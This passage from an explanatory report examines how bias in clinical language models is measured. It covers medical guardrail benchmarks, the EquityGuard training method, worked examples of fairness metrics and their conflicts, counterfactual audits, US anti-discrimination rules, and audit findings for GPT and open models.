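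#### How much of the score concerns discrimination

LingSante MedGuard's mean F1 across eleven test sets is 82.3% with 4 billion parameters, 82.4% with 9 billion and 87.4% with 27 billion. The developers published the test sets as LingSante MedGuardBench, which contains 7,294 pairs of answers. Each pair has two answers to the same question, one that meets the requirement and one that breaks it.

Only 266 of the pairs, or 3.6%, concern social ethics, and the benchmark has no other ethics items. The report has no separate count for discrimination within that group, so the share that tests for bias is probably smaller. Drug interactions alone account for 1,380 pairs. The headline figures are therefore very weak evidence about bias, and the two ethics scores are more useful to a hospital concerned about it. One comes from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with detailed grading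 criteria, and the other from MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests.

| Model | Ethics F1, HealthBench items | Ethics F1, MedSafetyBench items |
|---|---|---|
| LingSante MedGuard, 4 billion | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| LingSante MedGuard, 9 billion | 81.8% | 91.0% |
| LingSante MedGuard, 27 billion | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, before this training | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, before this training | 72.2% | 84.3% |
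| Qwen3.5, 27 billion, before this training | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.7% | 96.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 59.8% | 73.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 41.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 39.2% | 70.9% |

The F1 in this table is the average of two scores, one for safe answers and one for unsafe answers. On a test with equal numbers of each, a filter that passed everything would score 33%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored close to that on the HealthBench items. This is the most direct evidence here that general guardrails fit medicine poorly, although their developers did not build them to apply medical ethics.

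The largest LingSante model leads on both sets, but the smaller models' results are less impressive. The matched-pair percentages in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* imply that HealthBench supplied about 54 of the 266 pairs, or 108 answers, so one misjudged answer changes the score on that set by nearly a point. The 4-billion-parameter model's 0.8-point lead over its untrained version could be due to a single answer.

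Licensed physicians reviewed 500 of the ethics answers, nearly all of them, and found 99.2% of the labels correct. This supports the labels, but the high agreement also reflects how the developers made the test. Where a dataset had no suitable pair of answers, they constructed an answer that broke a chosen requirement and kept everything else intact. Bias written into an answer on purpose is probably easier to recognise than bias a model produces by itself. The test also contains one unsafe answer for every safe one, so a hospital can't use it to estimate what share of flags would be right on its own wards.

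### A separate MedGuardBench, built on patient profiles

A different team's benchmark with almost the same name, *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a guardrail takes the patient into account when it checks a prescription. For example, ibuprofen is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone who has kidney disease or takes warfarin, a blood thinner.

The benchmark contains 5,001 invented cases covering 87 common drugs. Each pairs a prescription with 20 facts about the patient, such as age, sex, allergies, kidney function and current medications. The guardrail has to classify the prescription as safe or unsafe for that patient and identify the risks from a list of 17. The profile has no field for race, and discrimination is not among the risks, so the benchmark doesn't test for bias directly. It is still relevant because the risks include age and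 pregnancy, so a correct guardrail has to treat patients differently by some protected attributes. A bias detector that flagged every such difference would be wrong.

The researchers ran the same cases with the profile filled in and with it blank, using both untrained models and models they had fine-tuned on cases involving other drugs.

| Model | Untrained, with profile | Untrained, profile blank | Fine-tuned, with profile | Fine-tuned, profile blank |
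|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 82.3% | 81.2% | 87.4% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.5% | 74.9% | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 78.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 79.6% | 81.4% | 90.0% | 74.6% |

Removing the profile hardly changed the untrained models' accuracy, and both Qwen3Guard models did slightly better without it. Khosravi and colleagues conclude that models don't use patient details properly unless trained to.

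The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks in the table. With the profile blank, the models still received a short description of the case, which often contained the decisive fact. One description was of a 72-year-old man taking warfarin and a daily aspirin, which is enough to identify the risk of bleeding. When the researchers removed the description as well, the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3Guard models fell to 68.9% and 68.3%. Giving untrained models another patient's profile also changed many of their verdicts. These models evidently respond to some patient details, but not reliably to the ones that matter.

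The types of error a model makes can also change while its accuracy barely moves. With the profile blank, the smaller untrained Qwen3 model wrongly flagged 18.9% of safe prescriptions instead of 10.0%, but it also caught more of the unsafe ones, so its accuracy stayed about the same.

Fine-tuning made the models use the profile, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 still had a false positive rate of 24.6%. The researchers reduced this to 17.1% by training the model to write out its evidence on each of the 17 risks before giving a verdict. Putting a ready-made check in the prompt didn't have the same effect.

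These gains mostly failed to carry over to real patients. On records from MIMIC-IV, the same Boston collection on which the stigma classifiers did badly, the fine-tuned models flagged 87% to 98% of the prescriptions labelled safe. The true rates may be lower, because the labels came from simple rules rather than from doctors. Khosravi and colleagues suspect that the invented profiles were too simple, and that the models learned to treat any detail about a patient as a sign of risk. If so, the guardrail would itself treat patients unequally, because it would wrongly block more prescriptions for people with long medical records, who are more often old or disabled.

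### EquityGuard

The opposite problem is that models often respond to details such as income or housing when they shouldn't. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, summarise a study by Ji and colleagues that tested how irrelevant details such as race, income, housing and disability affected GPT-4, Gemini and Claude when they matched patients to clinical trials and answered medical questions. Accuracy in trial matching was up to 10 points lower for underrepresented groups. On medical questions, error rates rose above 30% when the prompt mentioned that the patient was poor or homeless. GPT-4 was the most consistent but still showed mild bias.

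Ji and colleagues developed EquityGuard to reduce these differences. It uses a technique called contrastive learning to change how a model processes a case, rather than screening the model's answers.

A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and works from those numbers when it produces an answer. Contrastive learning trains a model on comparisons, so that texts that should be treated alike end up with similar representations and texts that should be treated differently end up further apart. To make a model ignore housing, for example, a developer could take a case of type 2 diabetes, a copy that adds that the patient is homeless, and a third case with a different disease. A common form of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

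loss = max(0, d(original, copy) − d(original, different case) + m)

where d is the distance between two representations and m is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose the copy is at a distance of 0.6 from the original, the different case is at 0.9, and m is 0.5. The loss is then 0.2. Training moves the copy closer to the original, or the different case further away, until the gap between the two distances is at least 0.5 and the loss is zero. From then on, the mention of homelessness should have much less influence on the answer, while the diagnosis still counts.

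According to Artsi and colleagues, EquityGuard improved measures of fairness by 28–32% without lowering overall accuracy. This gain is useful but leaves most of the problem in place. For instance, a 10-point gap in accuracy that shrank by 30% would still be 7 points.

The approach has a clear advantage over a filter because it acts on the model that gives the advice and doesn't depend on anyone recognising bias in a finished answer. But it produces no flags for a compliance officer to review, and the training needs access to the model's internal representations, which a hospital that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

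Someone also has to decide beforehand which details a model should ignore, and the right choice depends on the task. A patient's housing doesn't affect whether their tumour meets the criteria for a trial, but it matters when a doctor prescribes insulin, because patients normally keep unopened insulin in a refrigerator.

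## The view that bias is a difference between groups, and the measures that express it

In the emergency department described earlier, women received opioids less often than men who reported similar pain. A reviewer could not have seen this in any single chart, because a woman who went home with ibuprofen had received an ordinary treatment. The difference appears when someone counts the decisions for each sex and compares the totals.

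Researchers who define bias as a difference between groups treat fairness as a property of many decisions taken together, so they have to compute it over many patients. This approach examines the care people receive, which probably matters more to their health than wording does. It can also detect differences that nobody intended or noticed, and an outsider with the same data can check the result.

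The main difficulty is deciding what to compare between groups. Researchers have proposed several measures, and a model can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's chatbot reads patients' messages and refers some patients to urgent care. Two groups of 1,000 patients use it. In group A, 300 patients need urgent care, and in group B, 100 do. In each group, the chatbot refers 80% of the patients who need urgent care, and 80% of its referrals are correct.

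| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed urgent care, referred | 240 | 80 |
| Needed urgent care, not referred | 60 | 20 |
| Did not need it, referred | 60 | 20 |
| Did not need it, not referred | 640 | 880 |
| Share of all patients referred | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The error rates here describe the chatbot's referrals, whereas earlier they described a detector of biased answers. A false positive is now a patient the chatbot sends to urgent care unnecessarily, and a false negative is a patient who needs urgent care but doesn't get a referral.

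In the formulas below, D = 1 means the chatbot refers the patient, Y = 1 means the patient needs urgent care, and G is the patient's group. P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of patients in group a whom the chatbot refers.

### Equal rates of referral

Demographic parity is the simplest measure. It requires each group to receive the decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The chatbot refers 30% of group A and 10% of group B, so it fails the check by 20 percentage points. The hospital can run this check on the first day of service, because it needs only the decisions and each patient's group and doesn't have to know who was ill.

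For the same reason, demographic parity does not measure whether the decisions were right. A chatbot that made every decision correctly would refer 300 patients in group A and 100 in group B and fail just as badly, whereas one that tossed a coin for each patient would pass.

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested whether four commercial moderation services flag online comments at different rates depending on which group a comment mentions. It measured the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means equal rates. As a baseline, it used such a coin-toss, labelling comments at random, which is fair by this measure but useless for moderation. Google's gaps were close to the baseline's, OpenAI's were the largest, and all four services did worst on comments about sexual orientation. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made some gaps smaller and others larger, so a hospital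 that tunes a guardrail to reduce false alarms should check again how it treats each group.

Achara and Chhabra also used conditional statistical parity, which compares only cases that are alike in some legitimate respect L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = b)

In their study, L was how favourably a comment portrayed the group. In medicine, L could be a pain score or a diagnosis. The comparison of opioid treatment in the emergency department was roughly like this.

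This version suits medicine better than plain demographic parity, but it requires someone to decide which differences between patients are legitimate reasons for treating them differently. A hospital that compared only patients with the same insurance would miss undertreatment of Black patients that happened because more of them had poor insurance.

### Equal rates of error

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing errors instead. Their condition, equalized odds, requires

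P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, the formula compares patients who need urgent care, and the chatbot passes because it refers 80% of them in each group. With y = 0, it compares patients who don't need urgent care, and the chatbot fails because those in group A are almost four times as likely as those in group B to make an unnecessary trip. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only the first comparison, so the chatbot meets it.

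A perfect chatbot would satisfy equalized odds, which is a clear advantage over demographic parity. But to check this, the hospital has to know what happened to every patient, including those the chatbot told to stay at home. Some will have gone to another hospital, and others will have recovered without seeing anyone.

It also needs a lot of patients. Only 100 people in group B needed urgent care, so the estimate that the chatbot finds 80% of them could be off by about 8 points either way. A gap of less than about 9 points between the two groups could easily be chance. If the hospital looked separately at smaller groups, such as Hispanic women over 65, there would soon be too few patients for a useful estimate.

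Equal positive predictive value requires a referral to mean the same thing in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

The chatbot meets this condition at 80%. The data are much easier to collect, because urgent care staff see every patient who follows the advice and can record whether the visit was necessary. But the measure leaves out everyone the chatbot failed to refer. If the chatbot referred only 10 people in group B, 8 of them correctly, its positive predictive value for that group would still be 80%, even though it would miss 92 of the 100 patients who needed help.

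Calibration applies the same idea to a score. If S is the chatbot's estimate of the chance that a patient needs urgent care, calibration in both groups means

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

In each group, for example, 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should turn out to need urgent care. To check this, the hospital needs a numerical score and the outcomes for patients at every score level. A chatbot that answers in words may not produce a score.

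Calibrated scores aren't necessarily useful. If the chatbot gave everyone in group A a score of 0.3 and everyone in group B a score of 0.1, and those scores matched the actual rates in each group, it would be perfectly calibrated but would be scoring patients only by their group.

### Why the measures conflict

The example chatbot passes on false negatives and positive predictive value but fails on false positives. More training could not bring all three into line unless it made the chatbot's referrals perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why with an identity that holds in any group. If p is the share of the group that needs urgent care, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, then

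false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 8.6%, and for group B it gives 0.11 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 2.2%. The second and third factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p. If the groups differ in the share of people who need care and some referrals are wrong, a chatbot that finds some of the urgent patients can't have all three rates equal across the groups.

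The hospital could make the false positive rates match, but another measure would get worse. If it raised group B's rate to 8.6%, the chatbot would refer 77 healthy people in that group instead of 20, and only 51% of the group's referrals would be right. If it instead lowered group A's rate to 2.2% while keeping 80% of referrals right, the chatbot would find only 62 of the 300 patients in group A who needed urgent care.

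Demographic parity would also force the chatbot to make mistakes. If it had to refer 20% of each group, it would fail to refer 100 urgent patients in group A and would refer 100 people in group B unnecessarily, even if it knew exactly who was ill.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They asked for calibration in each group, and also for equal average scores across groups, both among people who need care and among people who don't. The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to p. If u is the average score of patients who need care and v the average of those who don't, then

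p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, which gives p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × v

For group A this means 0.3 × (1 − u) = 0.7 × v, and for group B it means 0.1 × (1 − u) = 0.9 × v. The same u and v can satisfy both equations only if u = 1 and v = 0, so the chatbot would have to give a score of 1 to every patient who needs urgent care and 0 to everyone else. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or the groups have the same level of need.

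Both papers discuss a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Its critics compared the false positive rates of Black and White defendants, while its makers compared positive predictive values, and both sides' figures were correct. A hospital and its critics could easily have the same kind of disagreement, since many illnesses are more common in some groups than in others.

The theorems don't make every disparity unavoidable. If the chatbot found 80% of urgent cases in group A and 60% in group B, that gap would not be mathematically necessary. Better accuracy also shrinks the gaps that are unavoidable. If the chatbot found 95% of urgent patients in both groups and 95% of its referrals were correct in both, the false positive rates would be 2.1% and 0.6%.

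Someone still has to choose which errors matter most, and the choice depends on what the model is used for. For triage, it seems most important to equalise false negative rates, because a missed emergency usually does more harm than a wasted visit. For involuntary psychiatric admission, false positives would deserve at least as much weight.

### When the target itself is wrong

All the error measures depend on Y, the record of who needed care. If that record is wrong for one group, a biased model can appear fair on these measures.

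*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. US health systems used the algorithm, which was not a language model, to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need.

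The algorithm's scores were well calibrated for cost across the two groups, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The algorithm looked fair by that measure, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care, and the algorithm had learned to predict that lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

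Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, hypothesises that a lack of understanding contributed to this and other failures. On this account, organisations carried out risk assessments and obtained ethics approvals, but the people who ran the systems didn't know how to tell whether they worked. The hypothesis fits the cost algorithm fairly well, because a routine check of its predictions against actual costs would have reassured the people running it.

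The triage example could have the same fault. Suppose the hospital counted patients as having "needed urgent care" only if a doctor later recorded a serious diagnosis, and doctors missed the diagnosis in another 100 patients in group B. Then 200 patients in the group needed urgent care. The chatbot referred only 100 people in group B, so it found at most half of those in need. Its actual false negative rate was between 50% and 60%, although the hospital's figures showed 20%.

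Many tests of medical language models have this weakness. For instance, an audit that scores a model against doctors' past prescriptions will mark undertreatment as correct wherever doctors undertreated the same patients. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use Y, which is a reason to compute it even where nobody expects the rates to be equal across groups.

### Similar patients, similar decisions

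Group averages can also hide unfairness to individuals. A chatbot could meet demographic parity by refusing urgent care to some very ill members of group A and referring healthy members of group B in their place. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition that compares people directly. For a yes-or-no decision and two patients x and x′, it can be written as

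|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where d is a distance that expresses how different the patients are for the purpose of the decision. If the distance is 0.05 and the chatbot refers the first patient with a probability of 0.60, it must refer the second with a probability between 0.55 and 0.65.

This condition is called individual fairness. It needs no group labels or outcomes, but it needs d, and medicine has no agreed formula for how alike two patients are. As with EquityGuard, someone has to decide which details about a patient should count. A hospital could also treat similar patients equally badly and still meet the condition.

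The distance d is easier to settle when two patients differ only in race. If race is irrelevant to the decision, d should be zero. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) cite individual fairness as the reason for their test in *Beyond Accuracy*. They added prefixes such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions and compared each answer with the answer to the same question without a prefix.

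Such tests use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's identity. The usual result is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, define it as

flip rate = (1 / |V|) × Σ 1[φ(v, c₀) ≠ φ(v, c)]

V is the set of vignettes and |V| is their number. φ(v, c₀) is the model's decision on vignette v with the reference description of the patient, and φ(v, c) is its decision with the changed description. The bracket equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. With 100 vignettes and 12 changed decisions, the flip rate is 12%.

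The test is popular because it needs no real patients and no record of who was ill, and a hospital can run it before using the model in patient care. The medical facts are identical in each pair, so a difference in the groups' true level of need can't explain the result.

A flip rate leaves out the direction of the changes. Suppose a model's decision to prescribe an opioid changes in 12 of 100 cases when the patient's race is switched between Black and White. If the Black patient is the one denied the opioid in all 12, the model is withholding pain relief from Black patients. If six changes go each way, Black and White patients receive opioids equally often. The flip rate is 12% in both situations, so an audit should report the changes in each direction separately. Some changes may also be due to chance, because a model can make different decisions on the same case.

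The flip rate also does not show whether either decision was medically right. Bellibatlu and colleagues have designed a variant that would count a pair only if both decisions fall within a range a clinician considers acceptable, but they have not yet reported results with it. They also list in advance the combinations of trait and decision where a difference can be clinically defensible, and exclude those from any claim of bias.

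### Why changing a word is weaker than changing a life

The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. If X is everything in the patient's record, the condition is

P(D(G←a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D(G←b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

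D(G←b) is the decision the patient would have received if their group had been b. To calculate it, researchers need a causal model, a set of equations describing how group membership affects the rest of a person's life and medical record. They use the record to estimate the background factors that group membership doesn't affect. Holding those fixed, they change the group, recalculate everything that depends on it, and compare the decisions.

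A Black patient with kidney disease might have a chart that shows a late diagnosis, poor insurance and four missed appointments. A word swap changes "Black" to "White" and leaves the rest of the chart alone. With a causal model, an evaluator would also estimate whether a White patient with the same background would have lived nearer a clinic, had better insurance and been diagnosed two years sooner. A language model that recommends less treatment for anyone who misses appointments will have a flip rate of zero, but it may still be unfair by the causal definition.

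Conversely, a swap may change the answer because the new text is odd, even if race has no effect on the advice. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used a program that set the patient's age to 45 when a question didn't state it, so a case about a newborn could begin with a 45-year-old. Another prefix described a patient, although the question that followed was about the statistics of a research study and had no patient. They therefore call their method a stress test and not a clean causal intervention.

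Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same distinction and try to limit this problem. The descriptions in all versions of their vignettes have the same grammar and number of words, whereas in an earlier design the versions for patients with limited English differed in form as well as content. The researchers also include control versions with an irrelevant attribute or a rare word, to measure how much any change of wording affects the model's output.

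The causal definition is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but it is very hard to apply. Researchers have not agreed on equations for how race shapes an American's medical history, and two reasonable causal models could lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. Swapping the words that state a patient's identity is probably the best practical test for now. If the decision changes more often than chance would explain, and in a consistent direction, the model being tested is almost certainly responding to those words. If the decision rarely changes, that is much weaker evidence of fairness, because real charts contain many other signs of a patient's race and income.

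### Turning an answer into a decision

Every formula above requires a yes-or-no decision or a number. A chatbot writes paragraphs, and an auditor who compared two of them word for word would nearly always find a difference.

One solution is to have the model choose from fixed options. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a model work through a case in stages, from triage to the final note, and return its decisions in labelled fields. They reduced these decisions to six yes-or-no outcomes: intensive care, hospital admission, high urgency, any opioid, a referral, and caution about controlled substances.

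Reducing each answer to yes or no makes the results countable but discards a lot of detail. The pain relief field has four levels: none, an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen, a weak opioid and a strong opioid. The outcome is "yes" for either kind of opioid. A model that recommended strong opioids for White patients and weak ones for Black patients would therefore have a flip rate of zero, as would a model that recommended ibuprofen for one group and nothing for the other. Urgency runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5, and only levels 1 and 2 count as high, so moving a patient from level 3 to level 5 would not change the outcome.

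The instructions gave no criteria for caution about controlled substances, so a "yes" could mean different things in different cases. If a field was missing or unreadable, the researchers dropped the comparison. This is standard practice, but it could hide a disparity if the model failed more often to produce a usable answer for one group.

Measures that compare only a model's final answers can miss bias in its explanations. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model may keep the same answer when the patient's group changes and still add assumptions about whether the patient takes their medicine or exaggerates pain. They therefore used another language model to judge the explanations separately.

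For a chatbot already in service, the hospital usually has only free text. A person or an LLM judge must read each answer and record whether the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor, and how soon. With thousands of answers, the hospital will normally use an LLM judge. If the judge misreads answers to one group more often, perhaps because those patients write in less standard English, its errors can make a disparity appear where there is none or hide a real one.

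### What US law requires

For US hospitals choosing a measure, the most relevant rule comes under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the current version in the Federal Register (2024). One provision, § 92.210, concerns "patient care decision support tools". It covers AI, formulas and paper flowcharts that support clinical decisions, whether they assist a clinician or act on their own, but not tools that handle only billing or scheduling.

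Hospitals, insurers and other organisations covered by the rule must not discriminate through these tools by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The provision does not specify a fairness measure or a limit on how large a disparity can be. HHS declined commenters' requests to require particular steps, such as staff training and annual reports. It decides each case on its facts, and expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small practice. HHS considers race "highly suspect" as an input but accepts that age often has a sound clinical purpose, and a hospital may meet its duty by showing that its use of age follows good evidence.

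The rule works well for the race-adjusted kidney formula, which has an explicit term for race. HHS explains that the formula required Black patients to have more advanced kidney failure before they could receive the same care. A hospital can find the term and switch to the newer formula.

The cost algorithm is a harder case. Commenters mentioned algorithms of this type, which predict need from past spending, but the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for tools that take race as an input could have missed it. HHS says the general ban still covers discrimination through proxies, variables that stand in for a protected trait. HHS doesn't require organisations to find every tool that uses a proxy, but it tells them to be careful with tools known to use one. The rule is also awkward to apply to a language model, because the model has no fixed list of inputs. It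 processes whatever the chart contains, which may or may not include the patient's race.

The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect in May 2025. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had by then removed several online compliance resources and begun a major reorganisation, which made its enforcement plans "less clear". In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rest, including protections against discrimination by race, age and disability. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the section 1557 rules on July 15, 2026.

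A change to a related law may matter more for group measures. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. HHS's regulations under Title VI used to cover disparate impact, where a policy has a worse effect on one group even if nobody intended it. In July 2026 HHS ended that form of liability, arguing that the old regulations encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to reduce their legal risk. Paula Stannard, director of its Office for Civil Rights, said that civil rights laws "protect Americans as individuals", which is close to the philosophical objection to demographic parity.

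LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI. The change's effect on section 1557 is still uncertain because that section takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS might also apply the narrower reading to a hospital's AI tools.

HHS will still consider group statistics, along with other evidence, when it judges whether discrimination was intentional. A gap in referral rates alone would probably be weak evidence of intent. A counterfactual test can show that the model's advice changed when only the patient's stated race did, so it would probably be stronger evidence, particularly if the hospital had seen the results and kept using the model.

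## Disparities found in clinical language models

Most audits of clinical language models use counterfactual pairs, and most report a disparity. The pairs vary the patient's race or sex, and sometimes also income or way of speaking. Young and Matthews cite two systematic reviews, of 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive. But the studies measure very different things, from how soon a child sees a doctor to which adjectives a model uses for a patient, and a large difference on one measure can matter less to patients than a small one on another.

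### Early audits of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Commercial models in 2023 repeated debunked beliefs about race, and GPT-4 invented patients who fitted stereotypes, but neither result showed how a model would handle a real patient's case. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*. They took 200 patients from published case reports, removed any mention of race, and then labelled each patient in turn as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a medical report on every version, with a diagnosis, treatment plan, expected cost and expected length of hospital stay.

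When the same patient was described once as white and once as Black, GPT-3.5 predicted a higher cost for the white version 59% of the time and a longer hospital stay 58.5% of the time. The gap between white and Asian versions was slightly wider. GPT-4's cost predictions were more even, but it still tended to predict longer stays for white patients. These percentages show how often one version received the higher figure, but not how much higher it was.

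The researchers also read some of the reports. In 11 of the 200 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the white version clearly better treatment, such as surgery for a white cancer patient and conservative care for a Black one. In another case it diagnosed HIV in the Black version, tuberculosis in the Asian version and a cyst in the white version. Some of these contrasts may be due to chance, because the researchers had only three reports per version and had set the models to give varied answers.

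The survival results are weaker. Yang and colleagues asked the models to predict the outcome for another 200 patients, all of whom had died. GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.9% of the white versions and 61.3% of the Black ones, a gap of 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 on each figure. GPT-4's predictions hardly differed by race, but it predicted death only about a third of the time. It also declined to give a definite cost in 29% of its reports, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5, and a model can look fairer partly because it gives fewer definite answers.

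Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, tested GPT-4 on a single invented case, a heart patient who insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They described this patient in 96 ways, varying sex, age, income, education and residence, and had GPT-4 write 100 nursing plans for each. Plans for the oldest patients were 62% more likely to involve the family and 33% more likely to cover pain relief. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings.

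Nurses who rated 500 of the plans found those for city patients slightly more complete, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but slightly less safe. With 9,600 plans, even small differences are statistically significant. Some of the differences could also reflect good nursing, since older patients more often depend on relatives. Because all the plans concern one angry patient, they are weak evidence of what GPT-4 would write for a calm one.

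### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The largest of these audits, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025), tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Half were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. Each case came in 32 versions that differed only in details such as the patient's race, income, housing or gender identity. The models made recommendations on triage priority, testing, treatment and mental health assessment. They produced more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six per model for each version of each case.

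The models' recommendations differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity in ways that the medical facts did not support. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the cases warranted.

That multiple compares the models' advice with medical need, not with their advice for other patients. If the models suggest too many assessments for everyone, part of the excess is unrelated to identity. A later study compared advice between patients and found a much smaller effect. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 digestive cases with the help of an OpenAI model and gave ten models 34 versions of each, one of which stated no identity. They asked the models whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral,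 and whether the bowel disease was functional, meaning it has no visible physical cause.

The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. Compared with the version that stated no identity, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for unhoused Black patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for patients with a low income. If a model referred 10% of patients when no identity was stated, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean it referred about 15% when the same patients were described as unhoused and Black.

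Unhoused people do have more mental illness on average, but suggesting an extra referral might still make a doctor quicker to put a patient's stomach pain down to stress. Neither study tested whether this happens, because no doctor acted on the advice. Omar's team plans to simulate longer conversations and try models in hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The two studies share three authors and much of their method, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

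### Emergency triage

Triage suits this kind of audit because each patient receives one of a few ordered levels, so a change of level shows who would wait longer. EQUITRIAGE, an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, found that changing only the patient's gender changed the triage decisions of five commercial models. The flip rate, or share of decisions that changed, ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%, which shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. Because the flip rate counts changes in either direction, it doesn't establish that women would wait longer than men.

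Hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers often use open models, which anyone can download. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten of these models on 352 real visits by children to an emergency department. The models rated each case's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers then added one line to the case, such as "Language: Requires interpreter at triage", and ran it again. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar details. They repeated the test on 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook.

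The table shows how often a line about race or language changed the level. Qwen2.5 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, MedGemma is Google's medical model, and GPT-OSS is OpenAI's open model.

| Model | Level changed, real visits | Level changed, handbook cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for triage | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 19.2% | 15.5% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 40.5% | 29.4% |
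| MedGemma, 27 billion, text-only | 71.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 57.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 52.8% | 26.3% |

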